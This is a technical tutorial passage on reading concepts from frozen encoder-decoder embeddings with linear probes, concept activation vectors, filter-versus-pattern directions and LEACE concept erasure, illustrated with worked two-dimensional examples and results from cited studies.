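# Reading concepts from frozen encoder-decoder embeddings with linear projections

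## Frozen encoders, decoders and linear concepts

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers. A decoder is a second network that turns such a list into an output, such as another sentence, a picture or a label. Engineers usually train the two together without deciding in advance which numbers, if any, should represent properties like the tense of a sentence or a smile in a photograph. Researchers can look for these properties after training by keeping the model fixed and searching for a simple linear function of the numbers that tracks each one. The alternative is to design the model so that particular parts of it must represent particular properties.

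The encoder E maps an input x to its embedding z = E(x), a vector of d numbers, and the decoder D maps z to the output D(z). A frozen model is a trained model whose weights and architecture stay unchanged while someone uses its outputs or embeddings to learn something outside the model, such as a direction or a small classifier.

### A sentence in 1,024 numbers

SONAR is a text model from Meta that covers 200 languages. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (*SONAR*, 2023) built it from an existing translation model, NLLB 1B, which has 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers. Such a model normally produces one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), and its decoder can use all of them at every step. Duquenne and colleagues averaged the token vectors into one and gave the decoder only that. The average has 1,024 numbers regardless of sentence length, according to *How do Multimodal Foundation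 Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024).

Their training combined three objectives. The main one was translation. The second, at a tenth of the weight, pulled the embeddings of a sentence and its translation together, and the third, at a hundredth, trained the model to rebuild a sentence from a corrupted copy. Duquenne and colleagues deliberately kept the weight on rebuilding small. When they instead added plain copying to translation at full weight, the score for reproducing the input rose from 28.6 to 94.6 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs to 100. So one vector can hold nearly all of a sentence. But the error rate in matching sentences to their English translations rose from 1.3% to 15.9%, because the model now represented different languages differently. What a frozen model's embeddings hold, and how they are laid out, therefore depends on the objective chosen for its training.

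They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder alone for another 50,000 steps. Reproduction improved from 32.4 to 41.7 BLEU, although the embeddings had not changed. In their round-trip example, a long sentence about a diabetes researcher in Nova Scotia keeps its names and institutions, but "cautioned" becomes "warned" and "early days" becomes "early stages". They warn that a decoder can restore information from its own model of language, so a detail in the output may not have been in z.

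### One vector or many

Passing the decoder only a single vector lowers translation quality. When trained only to translate, SONAR's design scored 2 BLEU below NLLB 1B when translating into English and 3.8 below when translating out of it. Many encoder-decoders avoid this loss by passing on a whole sequence or grid. For instance, the autoencoder in the image generator Stable Diffusion passes its decoder a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers at each position.

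Getting a single embedding from such a model requires pooling, usually by averaging. *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), which builds on that autoencoder, averages the outputs of its own vision encoder before fitting a linear classifier. This is reasonable for classification, but a decoder trained on the full sequence does not receive that average, so a finding about concepts in the average applies only to the average. In a model with a bottleneck, the pooled vector is the decoder's only source of information about the input. In *Omnilingual SONAR*, the successor to SONAR, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) first let the decoder draw on all the token vectors, then restricted it to one pooled vector of 1,024 numbers.

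Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021), in *Diffusion Autoencoders*, built an image encoder that outputs a single vector z of 512 numbers. Their decoder is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by z. To rebuild a particular photograph closely, the decoder also needs the right starting noise, which they obtain by running the decoding process backwards on the photograph. Keeping z and drawing new noise alters small details of the hair, skin, eyes or mouth, while changing z produces a different person. The noise is therefore a minor second channel of information, and searching z alone would miss any part of a concept that is encoded in the noise.

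A more recent design starts from an existing encoder. In *Adapting Self-Supervised Representations as a Latent Space for Efficient Generation*, Gui, Schusterbauer and colleagues (2025) froze all of a vision encoder except one learned input token and trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from a single vector, typically of 768 numbers. Reconstructions were poor when they froze that token as well; encoders made for recognition can leave out detail needed to reproduce an image.

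### Three kinds of model

SONAR and the diffusion autoencoder each pair an encoder with a decoder that generates a new sentence or image, so people can see in the output what a change in z did.

Most work on concepts in image recognition concerns an encoder followed by a classifier, where the output is only a label or a set of scores. Researchers pick a layer and treat everything up to it as the encoder and the rest as the classifier. The interesting concepts are usually missing from the output. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, gives the example of body parts inside a network whose output only indicates pedestrians.

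Other models are encoders used alone, such as BERT for text and HuBERT for speech, or encoders paired with a text encoder. CLIP, the best-known pair, is trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. These models have no decoder, so we cannot learn what a decoder uses by finding concepts in their embeddings. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) compares ways of finding concepts in BERT and HuBERT. It leaves out the methods that intervene on language models because it was unclear how to apply them to these encoders.

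An encoder trained without a decoder can be given one later. The unCLIP family of models generates images from a CLIP embedding, and *Vision Foundation Models as Generalist Tokenizers for Image Generation* (2026) reports that frozen vision encoders work well as the front end of an image generator. Researchers also train encoder-decoders and then discard the decoder. The interpretation of a result therefore depends on whether a decoder was attached and whether anyone ran it.

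### Concepts, subspaces and one projection by hand

A concept is a property people can name and label, treated as a variable with two or more values, such as smiling or not smiling, past or present tense, or which of 40 speakers is talking. A concept subspace is the set of directions in embedding space that researchers take to carry the concept. If one direction is enough, it is called a concept direction. Naowarat and colleagues define the subspace as the span of a list of basis vectors, meaning every vector that can be made by scaling and adding them. Any subspace fits this definition, so researchers still have to show that the one they propose for a concept such as smiling actually carries it.

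A linear projection maps the embedding to fewer numbers, or onto a subspace. In the second sense, it is a matrix P with P² = P, so projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once. Suppose an embedding is z = (1, 3, 2) and the direction for smiling is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1.

- The dot product is u·z = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 3. This one number is the reading for "smiling".
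- The projection onto the direction is 3 × u = (1.8, 2.4, 0).
- The remainder is z minus the projection, (−0.8, 0.6, 2). Its dot product with u is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so along u there is nothing left to read.

This projection is orthogonal because the part removed and the part kept are at right angles. An oblique projection reads along one direction, u, and removes along another, v. With v = (1, 0.5, 0), for which u·v = 1, the part removed is 3 × v = (3, 1.5, 0) and the remainder is (−2, 1.5, 2). The remainder's dot product with u is again 0, but the remainder itself differs from the orthogonal one. The distinction matters because the direction that best predicts a concept (the reading direction) may differ from the direction in which embeddings move when the concept changes (the writing direction).

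A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a concept from embeddings. For a yes-or-no concept, it computes a score, w·z + b, and converts it to a probability with the logistic function. If w is the u above and b = −2, the score is 1 and the probability is 0.73. For a concept with more values, the probe has one weight vector for each value. Probe accuracy is also a rough measure of an encoder's quality. Janeiro and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen embeddings in many languages and report an average accuracy of 71.1% for the new model, against 58.5% for SONAR.

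### Levels of access

A researcher's access to the model limits what they can establish. With only the embeddings, they can send in labelled inputs, collect the vectors, train probes, and check whether a probe still works after projecting out a subspace. These methods examine only the step from the input x to the embedding z. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish how a representation forms from how the model uses it in the step from z to the output, and they criticize the literature for often conflating the two. Even if a probe can read tense from a sentence embedding, the decoder may not use that direction when it generates a verb.

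Testing whether a decoder uses a concept requires running it on altered vectors. The basic method, described in *Diffusion Bridge AutoEncoders for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2024), is to fit a linear classifier w·z + b for a facial attribute, replace z with z + λw for some step size λ, and decode the result. If the attribute changes in the picture, the decoder responds to that direction. This needs no access to the weights, only a decoder that accepts a supplied vector. The same experiment works on a classifier, where the output to check is a label or score.

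Access to gradients adds the derivative of the output with respect to z. The derivative along a concept direction gives the effect of a very small step in that direction on an output, such as the score for "pedestrian". Schwalbe describes using it to measure how sensitive an image network is to a concept. Someone who can run the decoder could estimate the same quantity by trying small steps, one direction at a time, but one gradient computation covers all d coordinates for a single output score. Gradients also make it possible to train an added component by passing error signals through the frozen model without changing the model's weights.

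Strictly, a black box exposes only its inputs and outputs, so a model that also exposes its embeddings is partly open. In *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics*, Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) use the term more loosely, for language models whose learned representations are hard to interpret and control. In that sense, the model remains mostly a black box even when its gradients are available. A concept direction labels something in z but doesn't explain how the encoder's layers produced it.

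### Why linear structure was expected

The idea that concepts might be directions goes back to word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if adding one fixed vector changed male to female. The pattern was real but inconsistent. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one set of such analogies but less than 30% on a larger, more varied set.

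Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) later probed whole-sentence embeddings in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. They trained autoencoders on a million Wikipedia sentences, discarded the decoders, and trained classifiers on the embeddings. When the embeddings had enough dimensions, the classifiers picked the right band of sentence length 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common band. With 1,000 dimensions, they could tell which of two words came first in 91% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The classifiers had a hidden layer and could pick up non-linear patterns, so these results are not quite the early evidence for linear structure that people sometimes cite them as. For example, the study found that when embeddings were made by averaging word vectors, longer sentences had embeddings of smaller magnitude,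 which a single dot product cannot in general recover.

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread after 2022, when Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that neural networks represent features of the input as directions. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) pointed out that the hypothesis could mean at least three things: that differences between matched pairs such as king and queen lie along a common line, that a linear probe can measure a concept, or that adding a vector changes a concept without changing others. They treated a concept as a factor that can vary in isolation, and showed how the three meanings are connected in a language model.

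The model represents the text so far as a vector λ and each possible next word as a vector γ, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ·γ). If the next word must be "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If all such male-to-female differences point along one direction g, these log-odds are a positive multiple of λ·g, which is a linear probe. Adding to λ a vector a with a·g > 0 and a·h = 0, where h is the corresponding English-to-French direction, raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king". The vector that measures the concept, g, can therefore differ from the vector that changes it, a, in ordinary coordinates.

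Ordinary angles between concept directions are also suspect, because applying an invertible matrix to all the word vectors and a compensating one to the text vectors can change those angles without changing any probability. Park and colleagues therefore choose a special inner product, a rule for measuring angles, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Under that rule, g and a correspond to the same vector. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) considers the same kind of freedom to transform representations and concludes that there is a family of linear hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

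Park and colleagues found supporting evidence in LLaMA-2, a language model with no separate encoder and decoder. The part of the model their theory covers, a vector followed by a choice among words, most resembles an encoder with a classifier. The proof depends on that last step being a dot product. SONAR has 24 decoder layers between its embedding and its output words, so the theorem does not guarantee linear structure there, and it has to be checked case by case in such models.

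Evidence that models represent concepts linearly is mixed. Lee and colleagues list concepts that language models represent in other shapes, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, which refutes the claim that every concept is a direction. The weaker claim that some concepts are directions is nearly impossible to refute, and they propose replacing it with claims about one specific model, layer, concept and dataset. The choice of concept can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62% to 75% accurate. When researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours" from the perspective of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

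## Learning a concept's direction from labelled examples

To find a direction for smiling in a frozen encoder, a researcher collects photographs of people smiling and not smiling, embeds them, fits a linear rule to the embeddings, and tests it on held-out photographs. Choosing which vector to take from the fit is harder, because some common methods return a reading direction and others return a writing direction.

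### Collecting, embedding and fitting

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known version of this procedure for encoders followed by a classifier. They gathered images showing a concept, in some experiments only 30 from a search engine, and random images for contrast. They ran both sets through an image classifier up to a chosen layer and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of embeddings. The concept activation vector is the linear classifier's weight vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets. The image classifier does not need to be trained on labels for the concept. For example, a network trained to name objects such as zebras and fire engines can still yield a vector for stripes or for red.

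They then computed the share of images in a class, such as zebra, for which a tiny step along the vector would raise the class score. A share near one half means that the step has no consistent effect. The result can depend on the layer. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) fitted vectors for stripes at several layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and all were more than 96% accurate. Yet the results at a late layer suggested that stripes raised the scores for tiger and leopard, while those at earlier layers suggested that stripes made no difference. They recommend fitting vectors at several layers.

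High accuracy on the fitting data is weak evidence that a vector represents the concept. A plane can almost always separate 60 points in 1,024 dimensions perfectly, whatever their labels, so even a random set of images yields a vector. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues refit the vector, typically 500 times, with a new random contrast set each time, and keep the concept only if the scores differ consistently from one half. A simpler filter is accuracy on held-out data. In *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) dropped any concept that scored below 0.7 on validation data.

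Finding out what remains after removing the direction requires a third set of data, because the researcher must train a second classifier. Naowarat and colleagues therefore use separate sets to estimate the subspace, to train the probe used to examine it, and to test that probe.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers, z = (z₁, z₂), and that smiling and non-smiling faces are equally common. Smiling faces have the mean embedding m₊ = (1, 0) and the others have m₋ = (−1, 0). Around each mean the embeddings scatter with the same Gaussian noise, with covariance matrix

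S = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

Each coordinate has noise of variance 1, and the two noises are positively correlated. The second coordinate averages 0 in both classes and is useless on its own for detecting smiles.

The simplest estimator is the difference of class means, m₊ − m₋ = (2, 0), which points along (1, 0). Using this direction, we guess "smiling" whenever z₁ is above 0. For smiling faces, z₁ has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the guess is wrong when z₁ falls more than one standard deviation below its mean, which happens 15.9% of the time. By symmetry, the accuracy is 84.1% for both classes.

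The covariance method computes the covariance between the embedding and a label y that is 1 for smiling and 0 otherwise. If p is the share of smiling faces, this covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₊ − m₋), which here is 0.25 × (2, 0) = (0.5, 0). So for a yes-or-no concept, the method always gives the same direction as the difference of means.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) accounts for the noise within each class. It assumes that the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance S, and its weight vector is w = S⁻¹(m₊ − m₋), where m₊ and m₋ are the means of the positive and negative classes.

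- The inverse is S⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]].
- Multiplying it by (2, 0) gives w = (5.56, −4.44), which points along (1, −0.8).
- The score z₁ − 0.8z₂ has mean 1 for smiling faces and −1 for the others.
- Its noise has variance 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8² = 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6.
- Each mean is now 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations from the boundary, and accuracy is 95.2%.

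No other rule does better on these data. The improvement comes from z₂, which by itself holds no information about smiling. If z₂ is 1, the noise in z₁ is probably about 0.8, so subtracting 0.8z₂ from z₁ cancels much of it.

Logistic regression and the support vector machine find a weight vector w by minimizing an average loss over the examples. With labels t = +1 and −1, the loss for one example is log(1 + exp(−t(w·z + b))) in logistic regression and max(0, 1 − t(w·z + b)) in the support vector machine. Both methods usually add a penalty on the size of w. With plenty of data and a negligible penalty, they give the direction (1, −0.8) here, because for a given distance between the class averages, less spread in the scores means a lower average loss. A concept activation vector fitted this way is therefore a reading direction.

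### Why reading and writing directions differ

When a face in the example starts to smile, its embedding moves on average from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). The writing direction is therefore (1, 0), and the best reading direction, (1, −0.8), is 39 degrees away from it.

The distinction came from brain imaging, where researchers had treated a classifier's large weights as a map of the brain regions involved in a task. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed how this goes wrong. In its simplest example, one sensor records the signal plus a heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1), so the sensor without the signal gets as large a weight as the one with it. In another example, the sensor without the signal gets twice as large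 a weight. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

A filter is the weight vector, and a pattern is the direction in which the signal appears in the data. For a single filter w, the pattern is a = Cw / (w·Cw), where C is the covariance of the data with all classes pooled. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses the version for several filters to find which areas of the brain contributed to a decision.

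In the worked example, C is S plus the spread between the two means, which gives [[2, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. Multiplying C by w = (1, −0.8) gives (2 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (1.36, 0), and w·Cw is 1.36. Dividing Cw by w·Cw gives the pattern (1, 0), which is the writing direction. This calculation can recover the writing direction from only a trained probe and unlabelled embeddings, provided the probe is close to optimal.

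A classifier's weight vector can be a poor direction for editing. A common method adds a multiple of this vector to z and decodes the result. Suppose we start from the average non-smiling face at (−1, 0). Adding the difference of means gives (1, 0), the average smiling face, while adding 2 × (1, −0.8) gives (1, −1.6). Under the assumed noise, fewer than 3% of smiling faces lie as far from their mean as (1, −1.6), so a decoder may not have learned to decode such an embedding well.

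### Filters and patterns in image classifiers

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction between filters and patterns to concept activation vectors in *Navigating Neural Space*. Their pattern vector is the covariance between embedding and label, divided by the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no concept, this equals the difference between the class means. They compared the pattern vector with filters from support vector machines and from logistic, ridge and lasso regression.

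The first experiments used simulated points in two dimensions, where the concept shifts points along the horizontal axis. In one test, the horizontal coordinate was multiplied by 1,000. The pattern grew by the same factor, but the horizontal weight in logistic regression shrank by it, since the classifier can make the same predictions with a smaller weight on a larger number. In the worked example, a factor of only 10 leaves accuracy at 95.2% but changes the reading direction to (0.1, −0.8), which is now 83 degrees away from the writing direction. The second test added noise along a slanted line and rotated the line. The filter turned with the line, while the pattern kept pointing along the concept.

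In a third simulation, the model's output depended only on a direction perpendicular to the concept, so the correct sensitivity to the concept was zero. The pattern gave zero at every angle of the noise, but the filter gave positive or negative values depending on the angle. A researcher using the filter would have wrongly reported that the concept affected the model's output.

Pahde and colleagues trained VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 image classifiers on data with concepts they had inserted deliberately. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion collection, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated cartoon birds in which a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, defined each of ten species. Because they controlled the concept, they could produce the same image with and without it and take the difference between the two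 embeddings as the true direction.

In VGG16, the pattern was closer than the support vector machine's filter to the direction in which adding the concept changes the activations. This held at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three data sets. Rescaling the coordinates beforehand brought filters closer to that direction, but the pattern was still closer. Because the direction describes the effect of adding the concept, this comparison naturally favours a method that averages differences. These results support using the pattern to predict that effect, but the filter was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

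The bird images were used to check the sensitivity scores, because a classifier can identify a species only by using the part that defines it. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern gave the strongest possible score, while the filters understated the classifier's dependence on that part. In ResNet18, all the methods measured this dependence correctly.

They also used the vectors to retrain classifiers to stop relying on the planted concept. Retraining changes the weights, so the model is no longer frozen, but it is another test of the direction. On lesion images that all carried the timestamp, VGG16's accuracy was 28% before correction, 36% after correction with the support vector machine's vector and 69% with the pattern. But logistic regression did better than the pattern for ResNet18 on the X-rays, at 74% against 67%, and correcting ResNet18 with the pattern lowered its accuracy from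 84% to 76% on lesion images without the timestamp.

### Removing the concept with LEACE

Removing a concept from embeddings requires both directions. In the worked example, the reading direction (1, −0.8) detects smiles best, but if we remove it orthogonally, the component along (0.8, 1) remains, and the class means differ along that line too. The value of 0.8z₁ + z₂ averages 0.8 for smiling faces and −0.8 for the others, with noise variance 0.64 + 1.28 + 1 = 2.92 and standard deviation 1.71. Each mean is therefore 0.8/1.71 = 0.47 standard deviations from the midpoint, so a new classifier is still right 68% of the time.

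An older approach, iterative nullspace projection, removes one classifier's direction from the embeddings, trains another classifier on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats. With two-dimensional embeddings, the second round would remove the only remaining dimension.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what a removal has to achieve. They proved that three conditions are equivalent:

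- every class has the same mean embedding;
- every coordinate of the embedding has zero covariance with every class label;
- no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function, a family that includes the losses of logistic regression and the support vector machine.

If all classes have the same mean embedding, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. When the means are equal, the predictor gives them all the same score, so its overall loss is at least that of a constant guess with that score. Conversely, if a constant guess is the best linear predictor under the logistic loss, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero there, which forces the class means to be equal.

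Suppose we replace z with Pz + b, where P is a matrix and b a fixed vector. The new covariance with the labels is P times the old one, so P must send the old covariance to zero. In the example, P must send (1, 0) to zero. This condition fixes the direction along which points move, but not where they end up. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses the remaining freedom to change the embeddings as little as possible on average.

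The derivation starts by whitening the embeddings, that is, multiplying them by W = C^(−1/2), after which all coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. (If C has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of whitened ones. Because these are uncorrelated, the squared error from dropping some of them is just the sum of the separate errors, and the cheapest solution is to drop the part that covaries with the labels and keep the rest. Undoing the whitening gives

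r(z) = z − W⁻¹QW(z − m),

where m is the overall mean and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened covariance with the labels. For a yes-or-no concept with covariance vector c, the formula reduces to

r(z) = z − [u·(z − m) / (u·c)] c, with u = C⁻¹c.

It takes a reading along u and subtracts along c. With labels of +1 and −1, the example works out as follows.

- The covariance with the label is c = (1, 0), and the overall mean is m = (0, 0).
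- The inverse of the total covariance is C⁻¹ = (1/1.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 2]].
- So u = (1, −0.8)/1.36 and u·c = 1/1.36.
- The amount to subtract is z₁ − 0.8z₂, and subtracting it along (1, 0) gives r(z) = (0.8z₂, z₂).
- The smiling mean (1, 0) goes to (0, 0), and so does the non-smiling mean (−1, 0).

LEACE whitens with the total covariance, while LDA uses the within-class covariance. For a yes-or-no concept, both give the same direction, because the two matrices differ only by the spread along the line between the two class means.

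| Removal | z becomes | Class means afterwards | Mean squared change | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, along the reading direction (1, −0.8) | (0.39z₁ + 0.49z₂, 0.49z₁ + 0.61z₂) | ±(0.39, 0.49) | 0.83 | 68% |
| Orthogonal, along the mean difference (1, 0) | (0, z₂) | (0, 0) | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | (0.8z₂, z₂) | (0, 0) | 1.36 | 50% |

LEACE and orthogonal removal of the reading direction both place every point on the line through (0.8, 1), but they move the points there in different directions. Of the two, only LEACE makes the classes coincide. Removing the mean difference orthogonally also makes them coincide, but it discards the part of z₁ that could have been recovered from z₂. If each embedding's label is available at the time of removal, subtracting each class's own mean and adding back the overall mean is an even smaller edit, with a mean squared change of 1.

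Oblique projections can lengthen vectors. In the example, (0, 1) becomes (0.8, 1). When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of some language models, this growth compounded until the models failed. They fixed this by blending the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal one, and any such blend still makes the covariance zero.

The guarantee holds exactly only on the data used for fitting, and Naowarat and colleagues point out that many tests of erasure reuse those data. It also concerns average losses, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that some linear scores can still be useful for ranking when the class means are equal. Suppose a score is 1 for nine in ten members of one class and −9 for the tenth, while every member of the other class scores 0. Both means are 0, yet a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced sample correctly. In the worked example, no score can separate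 the classes after erasure, because the noise is the same in both and LEACE makes their distributions identical. In real embeddings the distributions may still differ, so a linear score or a non-linear classifier may still find the concept.

### Concepts with many values

For a concept with k values, such as 40 speakers, each method produces a set of vectors, and the concept subspace is their span. Let pⱼ be the share of examples with value j, mⱼ their mean embedding and m the overall mean. The formulas below follow Naowarat and colleagues, except that the ones here subtract m from each mⱼ.

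| Method | Vectors that span the subspace |
|---|---|
| Class means | mⱼ − m for each value j |
| Logistic regression | the weights wⱼ, where the probability of value j is proportional to exp(wⱼ·z + bⱼ) |
| LDA | leading eigenvectors of S⁻¹B, where B is the covariance of the class means |
| Covariance | the covariance of z with each 0-or-1 label, pⱼ(mⱼ − m) |
| LEACE | the same covariances, removed obliquely after whitening |

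The vectors pⱼ(mⱼ − m) add up to zero, so the class means and the covariance method span the same subspace, with at most k − 1 dimensions. They weight the values differently, but this matters only if a researcher keeps just the strongest directions. LDA also has at most k − 1 useful directions, which it chooses to keep the classes far apart relative to the noise within them. In logistic regression, adding the same vector to every wⱼ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between weights matter. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT, an encoder used alone, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

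Naowarat and colleagues turn a set of spanning vectors into a projection by using singular value decomposition to find perpendicular unit vectors with the same span. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix U, the projection is UUᵀ, which is orthogonal. For logistic regression and LDA, this is the same operation that left accuracy at 68% in the example. If a concept remains readable outside a subspace estimated this way, the orthogonal removal may be the cause, even when the directions are good.

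Support vector machines handle a concept with more than two values by splitting it into several yes-or-no problems. Kim and colleagues did this for textures, contrasting striped images with dotted and meshed ones instead of random images. The resulting vector separates stripes from other textures and is less likely to respond to texture in general.

### Small samples and penalties

With an embedding of realistic size, 30 examples per class may give a poor direction even when the method is right. Suppose z has 1,024 coordinates with independent noise of variance 1, and the class means are 2 apart. With n examples per class, the error in the estimated difference of means has expected squared length 2 × 1,024/n. For n = 30 this is 68, compared with 4 for the true difference, and the cosine between the estimated and true directions is only about 0.24. Raising the cosine to 0.9 takes around 2,200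 examples per class. The problem is worse for flattened grids, since a 7 × 7 grid with 512 channels has 25,088 coordinates.

LDA and LEACE also need an estimate of the covariance matrix, which for 1,024 coordinates has more than half a million distinct entries. If there are fewer examples than coordinates, the estimated matrix has no inverse, and directions in which the sample happens not to vary look free of noise.

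Adding more examples does not remove every source of variation in sensitivity scores. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) models the variance of these scores as a/N + b, where N is the number of examples and b is the floor that remains as N grows. In one set of results, for BERT on film reviews, which used regions from a non-linear classifier instead of linear vectors, b was 0.004 in the model's second layer and 0.037 in the fourth. The fourth-layer value corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.19 on a score between 0 and 1.

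A penalty on large weights makes the fit more stable, but it also changes the direction. Ridge regression, which adds λ times the squared length of w to the mean squared error, gives a multiple of (C + λI)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix. In the worked example, this direction is (1, −0.8/(1 + λ)). With λ = 1 it is (1, −0.4), with an accuracy of 91.7%. As λ grows, the direction approaches (1, 0) and the accuracy approaches 84.1%. A strong penalty thus moves the result from the reading direction towards the writing direction. Unlike the difference of means, ridge regression requires a choice of λ, so two researchers who report "the probe's weight vector" without stating λ may have vectors with different meanings. Pahde and colleagues found that filters were sensitive to the strength of the penalty and to the random seed, particularly when data were scarce.

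### Correlated concepts

If women smile more often than men in the sample, a direction learned for smiling will partly be a direction for gender. Kim and colleagues show this effect in an image classifier. They ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector learned from photographs of chief executives, and the top three all showed pinstripes.

The difference of means is especially sensitive to correlations between concepts. Suppose one concept moves embeddings by ±1 along the first axis, a second moves them by ±1 along the second axis, and the two agree in 80% of the examples. The difference of means for the first concept is then (2, 1.2), which is 31 degrees off. With noise of variance 0.1 in each coordinate, LDA's direction is only about 5 degrees off, because LDA gives less weight to directions that vary within each class, as the second concept's does. So a pattern is a reliable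 estimate of the writing direction only if other concepts are balanced across the classes. Sampling all combinations equally fixes this directly, as does computing the difference of means separately for each value of the second concept and averaging the results.

Nicolson and colleagues used synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes to test how associations between concepts affect sensitivity scores. When colour and shape were independent in the network's training data, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, their cosine similarity rose, and when red and triangle always occurred together, the two vectors were nearly the same. In the second case, "red" appeared to raise the score for the class of striped triangles. Yet the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, whatever their colour, so it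 probably was not using red. They also found that vectors for mutually exclusive colours pointed in partly opposite directions, so a vector for "red" also encodes "not blue" and "not green".

The choice of contrast set matters for similar reasons. In a melanoma classifier, Nicolson and colleagues fitted vectors for clinical signs such as irregular streaks, using 70 images per concept. Accuracy was 50% to 65% with random images as the contrast set, and 60% to 75% with images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign. Simple visual features such as dark corners or a ruler reached 80% to 90%. When accuracy is as low as it was for the clinical signs, much of the direction of a vector labelled "irregular streaks" may come from other differences between the two sets of images.

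When two concepts are correlated, erasing one with plain LEACE can also remove information about the other. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a variant that still equalizes the class means but preserves the covariance between the embedding and a chosen task label.

### Concepts tied to a place in the image

A classifier trained on a flattened grid has separate weights for each position, so if its training images have stripes on the left, it can learn a vector for "stripes on the left". To show this, Nicolson and colleagues reshaped the vector into the original grid and computed its length at each position. When the concept could appear anywhere in the examples, the lengths averaged over many fits were roughly uniform, although single vectors could still favour some positions. When they restricted the concept to one side, the weights were concentrated on that side and close to zero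 on the other.

They also used this deliberately, training a network to recognize a class defined as striped triangles on the left and fitting separate vectors for stripes on each side. The score for "stripes on the left" was high, while the score for "stripes on the right" was often indistinguishable from a random vector's. The network therefore treated stripes differently depending on where they appeared, which a single vector for stripes would have hidden.

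Averaging the grid over positions before fitting forces the weights to be the same everywhere. This removes the dependence on position and leaves far fewer weights to estimate, but the resulting vector cannot be used to locate a concept. If an encoder outputs a single vector, the weights cannot be arranged back into a grid, so the dependence is harder to notice. A researcher can still test for it by fitting on examples with the concept on one side and measuring accuracy on examples with the concept on the other.

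## Testing whether a subspace holds the concept

A probe with high accuracy on held-out data may be detecting something that accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probes*, using ResNet-50, an encoder followed by a classifier, and 148 kinds of object. For horses, for example, they trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then trained a second probe, using only images without horses, to separate 50 that the first probe had mistaken for horse images from the others. Averaged over all the objects, these second probes still detected the real object with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary probes. The directions of the two probes for an object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Much of an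 ordinary probe's accuracy therefore probably comes from things that tend to accompany the object.

Probe accuracy also leaves open whether the concept can be read elsewhere in the embedding, and whether the direction carries other concepts too.

### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

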